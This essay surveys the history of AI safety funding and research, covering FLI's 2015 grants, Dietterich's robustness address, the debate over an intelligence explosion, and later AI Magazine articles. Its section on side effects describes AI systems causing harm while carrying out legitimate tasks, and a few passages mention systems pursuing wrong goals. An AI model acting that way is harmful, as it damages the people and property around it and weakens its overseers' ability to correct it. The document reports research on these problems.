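Nearly 300 applicants asked for a total of $105 million. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) chose 37 projects and announced awards of about $7 million. The amounts on its published list add up to $6.7 million, and its current page, *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, gives a total of $6.5 million. By the published figures, about one in eight applicants received a grant, and the awards came to about a sixteenth of the money requested. Open Philanthropy, a funder set up by the charity evaluator GiveWell and the foundation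 Good Ventures, contributed $1.186 million, and Musk's gift paid for the rest. FLI kept the remaining $4 million or so of Musk's money for later rounds.

These were large sums for the field. In *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015), GiveWell estimated the annual budgets of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Future of Humanity Institute, two of the few organisations already working on such risks, at about $1 million each. Spread over three years, the new grants roughly equalled those two budgets combined.

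### What the money paid for

The largest award, $1.5 million, went to Nick Bostrom at Oxford for a joint AI policy centre with Cambridge. Four grants supported conferences and education, and the other 32 went to research projects, averaging just under $150,000 each. Many of the projects closely fit one of the paper's headings, although FLI did not sort them that way.

| Heading in the priorities paper | Project | Amount |
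|---|---|---|
| Employment | Michael Webb, Stanford: the best transition to an AI economy | $76,318 |
| Law and ethics | Peter Asaro, The New School: liability for harm done by autonomous systems | $116,974 |
| Verification | Alex Aiken, Stanford: proofs about the mathematics inside AI software | $100,813 |
| Validity | Stuart Russell, Berkeley: aligning a system's values with people's | $342,727 |
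| Security | Benjamin Rubinstein, Melbourne: testing the security of machine learning | $98,532 |
| Control | Paul Christiano, Berkeley: oversight based on what a person would have done | $50,000 |

Aiken proposed software that takes a set of beliefs expressed as probabilities, writes a program to update them as evidence comes in, and proves that the program obeys the laws of probability. Christiano looked for a middle way between a system that asks a person about every decision, which is safe but slow, and one that pursues a goal unsupervised. His system would predict what its operator would have decided and do that. It could still cause harm if it predicted wrongly, and some decisions might be too complex for the operator to judge, so Christiano planned to study both problems.

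Owain Evans of Oxford received $227,212 to work on the weakness in inverse reinforcement learning shown by the example of the smoker. Evans wanted algorithms that could infer the preferences of people who procrastinate, act on impulse or plan badly, and he intended to compare the results with what people said they preferred.

Many of the winners had helped to start the program. Russell had co-written the January document and received the largest of the 32 project grants. He, Selman and Francesca Rossi had been on the conference's organising committee, and Bostrom had been a speaker. Dewey, who helped to run the competition, worked at Bostrom's institute. GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) disclosed further friendships and past jobs linking Open Philanthropy's staff to the applicants. This overlap makes the list of winners a poor measure of how far interest had spread, although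 overlap is hard to avoid in such a small field and outside experts did review the proposals.

AAAI was also well represented among the grant winners. Dietterich won $200,000 for work on systems that detect unfamiliar inputs, and Manuela Veloso, a past president, won the same amount for work on systems that explain their decisions. When Etopia News (2015) asked Dietterich how the grants related to AAAI, he said that promoting the responsible application of AI was one of the association's purposes.

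### Open Philanthropy's reasons and reservations

Open Philanthropy joined because its staff thought there were more good proposals than the $6 million available could fund. They also saw the competition as the first to offer mainstream academics money specifically for AI safety, and worried that talented applicants who were rejected might not come back. The terms of Musk's gift made the shortage worse because FLI had to spend $2 million in each of three years, so every one-year or two-year project it chose would leave money unspent at the end. Open Philanthropy's contribution had no such condition.

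Its staff thought the biggest risk was that the research would not help. They also saw some danger that more attention to AI would lead to bad regulation, though on balance they expected the grants to make that less likely. And they thought some grant winners would have found money elsewhere.

They said that the process had run on a compressed schedule and that some applicants were unsure what kinds of research were eligible. FLI had advertised project grants of $100,000 to $500,000 but later told finalists that proposals below $100,000 had a better chance. Ten of the 32 project grants fell below $100,000, three of them by less than $2,000. One of the smaller grants, for $49,310, would help pay for one part-time researcher for a year, as Grace (2015) explained in *New funding for AI Impacts*.

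Some strong proposals from leading institutions dropped out between the two rounds. Open Philanthropy suspected that this was partly because the budgets were low, since a 15-page proposal is a lot of work for a small grant. It also suspected that this was one reason so few winners worked on deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks. It did not get to ask the people who withdrew. Only one winning project had deep networks in its title, a $121,642 project by Fuxin Li of Georgia Tech on predicting when such networks will be wrong. In hindsight, the shortage of deep learning projects was the program's most serious gap, because deep learning became the basis of the most capable AI systems.

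### What came of the grants

A year and a half after the projects began, Open Philanthropy published an assessment of the program. By then, FLI had counted 43 peer-reviewed papers and 87 workshops that grantees had organised or attended. Dewey, who had moved to Open Philanthropy, judged four projects particularly likely to help the field grow. Nine others looked good enough that Open Philanthropy might have funded them itself, and they probably would not have happened without the program. Open Philanthropy probably would not have funded the six projects on policy and strategy. Eight grants had gone to people in the effective altruism movement who might well have done similar work anyway.

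Dewey was assessing a program he had helped to run, and he had little confidence in these judgments because nobody had evaluated the projects in depth. His judgments are still more informative than the number of papers, which measures activity rather than usefulness. Dewey also wrote that Open Philanthropy had become more worried that researchers would label work they already planned to do as AI safety. FLI had tried to prevent this by asking for projects that conventional funders would reject, but a reviewer cannot easily tell from a proposal what its author would have done without the money.

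The clearest sign of influence beyond FLI came from the NSF, which funds far more research. One of its program directors contacted Russell, partly because of the open letter, and Russell argued for including language similar to FLI's in an NSF call for proposals. Open Philanthropy did not know whether the grants had also contributed to the director's decision to contact him. It thought a U.S. military research program on explainable AI might also be related to the publicity, but had no specific evidence.

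In January 2017, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) replaced its list of research problems with a much longer one, *The Landscape of AI Safety and Beneficence Research*. Richard Mallah, who had worked on the first draft of the priorities paper, wrote it for FLI's next conference. He kept verification, security and control as main headings, renamed validity "validation", and added a heading on the foundations of rational decision-making. He arranged dozens of narrower problems under these headings, many from research agendas that other groups had published since 2014. Employment and law, which had taken up much of the 2015 paper's short-term part, were no longer main headings.

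## Dietterich's 2017 address and the magazine's later articles on safety and ethics

Thomas Dietterich's presidential address to AAAI was about robustness. He gave it on 14 February 2016 at the society's conference in Phoenix, according to FLI's page on his grant (Kumar, *AI Researcher Thomas Dietterich*, 2016). AI Magazine printed the address in Fall 2017 as *Steps Toward Robust Artificial Intelligence*. Dietterich (2017) argued that governments and companies were starting to use AI where mistakes could kill people, and that the technology was not yet robust enough. The FLI grant partly supported his work on the address.

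### Why no model is complete

Dietterich listed self-driving cars, surgical robots, automated trading, control of the power grid and autonomous weapons as examples of high-stakes uses. He thought that nobody should deploy such weapons without strong guarantees of robustness, and that a treaty banning them would be safer. He wanted AI to withstand cyberattacks, badly specified goals and errors by its operators, but he devoted the address to mistakes and gaps in a system's model of the world.

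Some gaps in a model are unavoidable because nobody can list every condition an action depends on (a car won't start with a potato in its tailpipe) or every consequence it may have. A larger model also needs more data, because the error rate of a learning system is roughly proportional to the model's complexity divided by the amount of training data. Dietterich concluded that every AI system will have to act on an incomplete and partly incorrect model. It has to cope with both known unknowns (uncertainties that its model represents) and unknown unknowns (aspects of the world that its model leaves out). He collected eight ideas from AI research for doing this.

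| Problem | Idea | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Known unknowns | Robust optimisation | Choose the plan that does best against an adversary who can alter the model within a budget |
| Known unknowns | Regularisation | Penalise complex models, which tend to memorise their training data |
| Known unknowns | Risk-sensitive objectives | Give bad outcomes more weight than an average would |
| Known unknowns | Robust inference | Reason with a range of probabilities instead of a single estimate |
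| Unknown unknowns | Detecting model failures | Notice unfamiliar inputs before acting on them |
| Unknown unknowns | Causal models | Learn causes, which carry over to new settings better than correlations do |
| Unknown unknowns | Portfolios | Keep several methods in case one fails |
| Unknown unknowns | Expanding the model | Add knowledge and keep testing it for errors |

Dietterich's evidence for portfolios came from SATzilla, a program that picks among several solvers for logic problems. It solved 92% of one set of problems within the time limit, compared with 80% for the best single solver. But a logic solver can check whether its answer is correct, and he noted that combinations of machine-learning systems lack this advantage.

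### Planning for the worst outcomes

A standard planner maximises the average return. Dietterich pointed out that a conservation plan can have a good average even if the species goes extinct a quarter of the time. One alternative is to maximise the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average return over the worst fraction α of outcomes. In Dietterich's illustration, α is 0.1. The worst 10% of outcomes average 3.06 under a standard plan and 3.94 under the plan with the best CVaR, which gives up some of the high returns.

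*Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (Chow, Tamar and colleagues, 2015) had proved that this kind of caution also protects against errors in the model's probabilities. The errors can be treated as the work of an adversary who wants to lower the average return and may multiply the probability of any course of events by up to η. Since the probabilities must still add up to 1, the adversary does best by multiplying the probabilities of the worst outcomes by η until those outcomes account for all the probability. If η is 10, the worst tenth of outcomes becomes the whole distribution, so the new average is the old CVaR at α = 0.1. In general, α = 1/η.

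Suppose a risky plan returns 10 nine times out of ten and 0 otherwise, an average of 9. A cautious plan returns 7 nine times out of ten and 6 otherwise, an average of 6.9. With α = 0.2, CVaR is the average of the worst 20% of outcomes. For the risky plan, half of those are 0 and half are 10, so its CVaR is 5. The cautious plan's CVaR is 6.5. An adversary with η = 5 produces the same averages by raising the chance of each plan's bad outcome from 10% to 50%. A planner who fears that failure may be five times as likely as the model predicts should choose the cautious plan, despite its lower original average.

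In a plan with many steps, the adversary has one budget for the whole sequence. If it makes one accident five times as likely, it cannot also make a second accident in the same sequence more likely. This makes the method less pessimistic than assuming the worst at every step.

However, CVaR helps only with known unknowns, because an event missing from the model has a probability of zero, and multiplying zero by η still gives zero.

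Finding the best plan has also turned out to be harder than it seemed in 2015. Chow and colleagues proposed an algorithm that they expected to find the best plan for every value of α at once. *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (2023) contains an example in which that approach picks a plan whose estimated CVaR is 100 but whose true CVaR is 0. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (2025) contains an example in which no single rule based on the current situation and risk level can be best for three starting values of α, because it would have to take three different actions at the same time. The equivalence between caution and robustness still holds, but planners need other ways to use it.

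### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

Dietterich's group at Oregon State University had encountered unknown unknowns in its own work. It had trained a vision system to sort stream insects into 54 groups, because scientists count these insects to monitor the health of fresh water. The system did well on the groups it was trained on, but real samples also contain leaves, twigs and other species. Training had divided all possible images among the 54 groups, so the system had to classify even a twig as an insect. Even when the researchers let it abstain when its confidence was low, it rejected more than 20% of the familiar insects and accepted more than 20% of the novel items.

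The group then tried putting a separate anomaly detector in front of the classifier. The detector scores how unusual each input is and rejects anything above a threshold. In one test, the researchers trained it on the letters A and B, then tested it on the whole alphabet. To miss fewer than 5% of the new letters, it had to reject half of the As and Bs.

According to Kumar, the group found that as its training set grew, one standard method became more confident that novel items belonged to familiar classes. By 2018 the researchers had an algorithm that could set the threshold to catch, for example, 99% of novel items with high probability. It needs a representative sample of the inputs the system will receive and an estimate that does not understate how many are novel. The guarantee does not limit false alarms, and it no longer holds if the world changes so much that the sample is unrepresentative.

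These figures are now out of date. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CUBE*, trained a classifier of Central American insects to draw a separate boundary around each known species, using pictures of other species that resemble it. In tests with unknown insects from Barro Colorado Island in Panama, when one type of error (missed novelties or false alarms) was held at 5%, the other was about 16%. The classifier also named about 95% of the known insects correctly. The tasks differ too much for an exact comparison with Dietterich's results, but this is far better than 20% for both types of error.

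It is less clear how well such detectors handle novelties unlike any their designers collected. Researchers often tune a detector on part of a set of unfamiliar images and test it on the rest. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset identity, not novelty*, instead withheld whole datasets. They scored detectors by how often a novel image gets a higher anomaly score than a familiar one, where guessing would score 50%. On one standard benchmark, CIFAR-100, a detector that used no novel images scored 80.8%. A heavily tuned one appeared to reach 94.5%, but its score fell to 74.7% on datasets it had not seen, because it had largely learned to recognise the datasets used to tune it. Tuning a single number on a designated validation set caused no such problem.

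Training on broader data does not by itself remove this difficulty for general-purpose models. *TerraIncognita* (2025), a benchmark for discovering insect species, notes that models trained on images and text from across the internet still tend to choose from a given, limited list of answers.

Safety engineers also distinguish between the reasons an input is unfamiliar. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, use the example of a car built for Europe. Its designers didn't plan for Chinese road signs. They did plan for rare European signs, but these may be scarce in the training data, and the model may fail to learn another sign even though the data include it. More data would help with the rare signs, but the car also needs a safe response to things its designers never planned for. Dietterich suggested slowing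 down and pulling over as a general rule, but he told FLI that braking for an unidentified object could cause a collision if the object was a patch of snow on an icy road.

### A sceptic who still expected superhuman AI

The issue with Dietterich's address also contained an attack on the idea of an intelligence explosion. Walsh (2017), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, gave six reasons to doubt that machines will improve themselves at an exponential rate:

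- Speed is not intelligence. A dog that thinks faster still won't play chess.
- Human intelligence is one point on a wide spectrum, so passing it need not set off rapid growth.
- Being good at a task differs from being good at improving how one learns.
- Each improvement may be smaller than the one before.
- Intelligence may have natural limits, as the speed of travel does.
- Some problems are so hard that even exponentially growing computing power will not solve them.

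Walsh considered the point about learning one of the strongest. He observed that deep learning had greatly improved speech recognition but not deep learning itself, because people had made all the advances in the algorithms. His observation covered the years up to 2017, and it is no longer persuasive once AI systems contribute to AI research.

The argument from shrinking gains depends on how fast the gains shrink. Walsh noted that if each gain is half the previous one, the system never more than doubles its intelligence. But if the first gain is 50% and each later one is 99% as large as the one before, the total approaches 51 times the starting level. Diminishing returns can therefore rule out endless growth and still let machines far exceed human ability.

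Yampolskiy (2017) went through the same arguments in *The Singularity May Be Near* and reached similar conclusions, but thought a singularity more likely than Walsh did. Walsh still expected superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years and wanted people to start planning for its effects on work and war. His article is a poor argument against safety research, because a machine that overtakes people gradually can still have the wrong goal.

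### Side effects and an oath

In 2021 the magazine printed two very different responses to the risk of harm in the same issue. One, *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* by Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, cited both the priorities paper and Dietterich's address. It is about the harm a system does while carrying out a legitimate task. In one example, a robot vacuum cleaner in Florida ran over animal mess and spread it around the house. In another, self-driving cars in Boston stopped for seagulls that did not move, because the cars lacked the information that they could edge forward and startle the birds.

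The seagull case shows why Saisubramanian and colleagues separated side effects from the problem of giving a machine the wrong values. Users wanted the cars to avoid obstacles, and engineers solved the problem by adding the missing knowledge. The article classifies side effects by properties such as severity, reversibility, and whether the system can avoid them and still finish its task.

One method that Saisubramanian and colleagues describe puts the task first and lets the user decide how much performance to give up to reduce side effects. Suppose a car's fastest route takes 20 minutes and its owner allows 10% more. The car considers every route of up to 22 minutes and takes the one on which it will splash the fewest pedestrians. It learns from people's feedback what counts as a side effect. In Dietterich's FLI project, the system instead rules out unsafe actions first and then pursues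 its goal. Saisubramanian and colleagues accepted that putting the task first was unsuitable when side effects are dangerous.

They concentrated on milder harms, partly because designers generally test for catastrophic failures before release. This assumption is optimistic if, as Dietterich argued, nobody can list all the consequences of an action. But milder harms are more common, and a company is unlikely to withdraw a product because of them, so methods for adjusting a system already in use are clearly useful.

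The other article, *Do we need a Hippocratic Oath for artificial intelligence scientists?*, was by Nikolaos Siafakas, a professor of thoracic medicine at the University of Crete. He proposed that computer science students swear, preferably at graduation, to make AI safe and beneficial and never to use it for lethal weapons. He worried that superintelligent AI might be humanity's last invention and thought that existing ethical codes were too rarely put into practice. He argued that an oath would make each scientist personally responsible. Earlier proposals for a scientists' oath had failed, perhaps because they came after the nuclear bomb, while AI researchers could still act in time.

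Siafakas conceded that the original oath had not prevented Nazi medical crimes or the Tuskegee syphilis study, in which American doctors left patients untreated. He therefore also wanted ethics committees, regulators with influence over funding and an international treaty, which would probably do more than the oath. One penalty he suggested was losing the right to work in AI, but that requires a licensing system like medicine's, and programmers generally need no licence. Legal scholars later took up the idea of an oath. *AI's Hippocratic Oath* (Sharma, 2025) likewise placed the main problem with the engineers who create AI, not with the technology.

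### A new meaning for "beneficial AI"

The magazine titled its Spring 2024 issue "Beneficial AI". The 2015 priorities paper had paired "beneficial" with "robust" and treated a good outcome as something researchers would have to work out how to secure. In the 2024 issue, "beneficial" described useful applications. Georgia Tech, whose Ashok Goel co-edited the issue, said all of its contents were directed at using AI for the good of society. Most of the issue was reports from 18 research institutes funded by the NSF and the U.S. Department of Agriculture. Four of the institutes work on food and farming, and others on subjects such as education, weather and chemistry.

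*AI Magazine* was still publishing articles on robustness in 2024. dblp, an online index of computer science publications, lists four in Volume 45 with "robust" or "robustness" in their titles, on subjects such as computer vision and decision-making. None of them appeared in the "Beneficial AI" issue. Robustness and benefit, the two halves of the 2015 aim, had become separate subjects, at least in the magazine's titles.

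The Summer 2024 issue included an article closer to the long-term part of the priorities paper, Adeniyi Fasoro's "Engineering AI for provable retention of objectives over time". Proof that a system will keep its objectives would be valuable if those objectives were right, but people would need a system with the wrong objectives to be corrigible. Other articles that year covered the European Union's AI Act, fairness and the difficulty of explaining AI decisions. In one, Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld argued that an AI system's explanations rarely help a person and the system together do better than either alone.

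### Safety at AAAI since 2023

The magazine's coverage remained broad in 2025. dblp's *AI Magazine, Volume 46* lists a survey of security and privacy in machine unlearning, the removal of particular data's influence from a trained model, and a study of how reliably language models respond to prompts that contain misinformation. The magazine also returned to the moral standing of machines, which LaChat had discussed in its pages in 1986, when he worried about wronging a machine by creating it. In "Against AI welfare", which researchr, another publication index, lists in the third issue of 2025, John Dorsch, Mariel Goddu and seven colleagues argued that care should go to living beings before AI. They were concerned about who would lose out if people started caring for machines.

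AAAI has also taken up safety outside the magazine. Its current and former leaders published a letter on AI's benefits and risks in 2023, and the society later convened a presidential panel on the future of AI research. Its conference, which publishes far more technical papers than the magazine, had a special track on safe, robust and responsible AI in 2024. That track has a separate issue in Wooldridge's *38th AAAI Conference on Artificial Intelligence 2024. Proceedings* (2024). The 2025 conference had a track on alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. AAAI's *Archives* list Walsh, who was sceptical in 2017, as one of the three editors of the 2025 proceedings.
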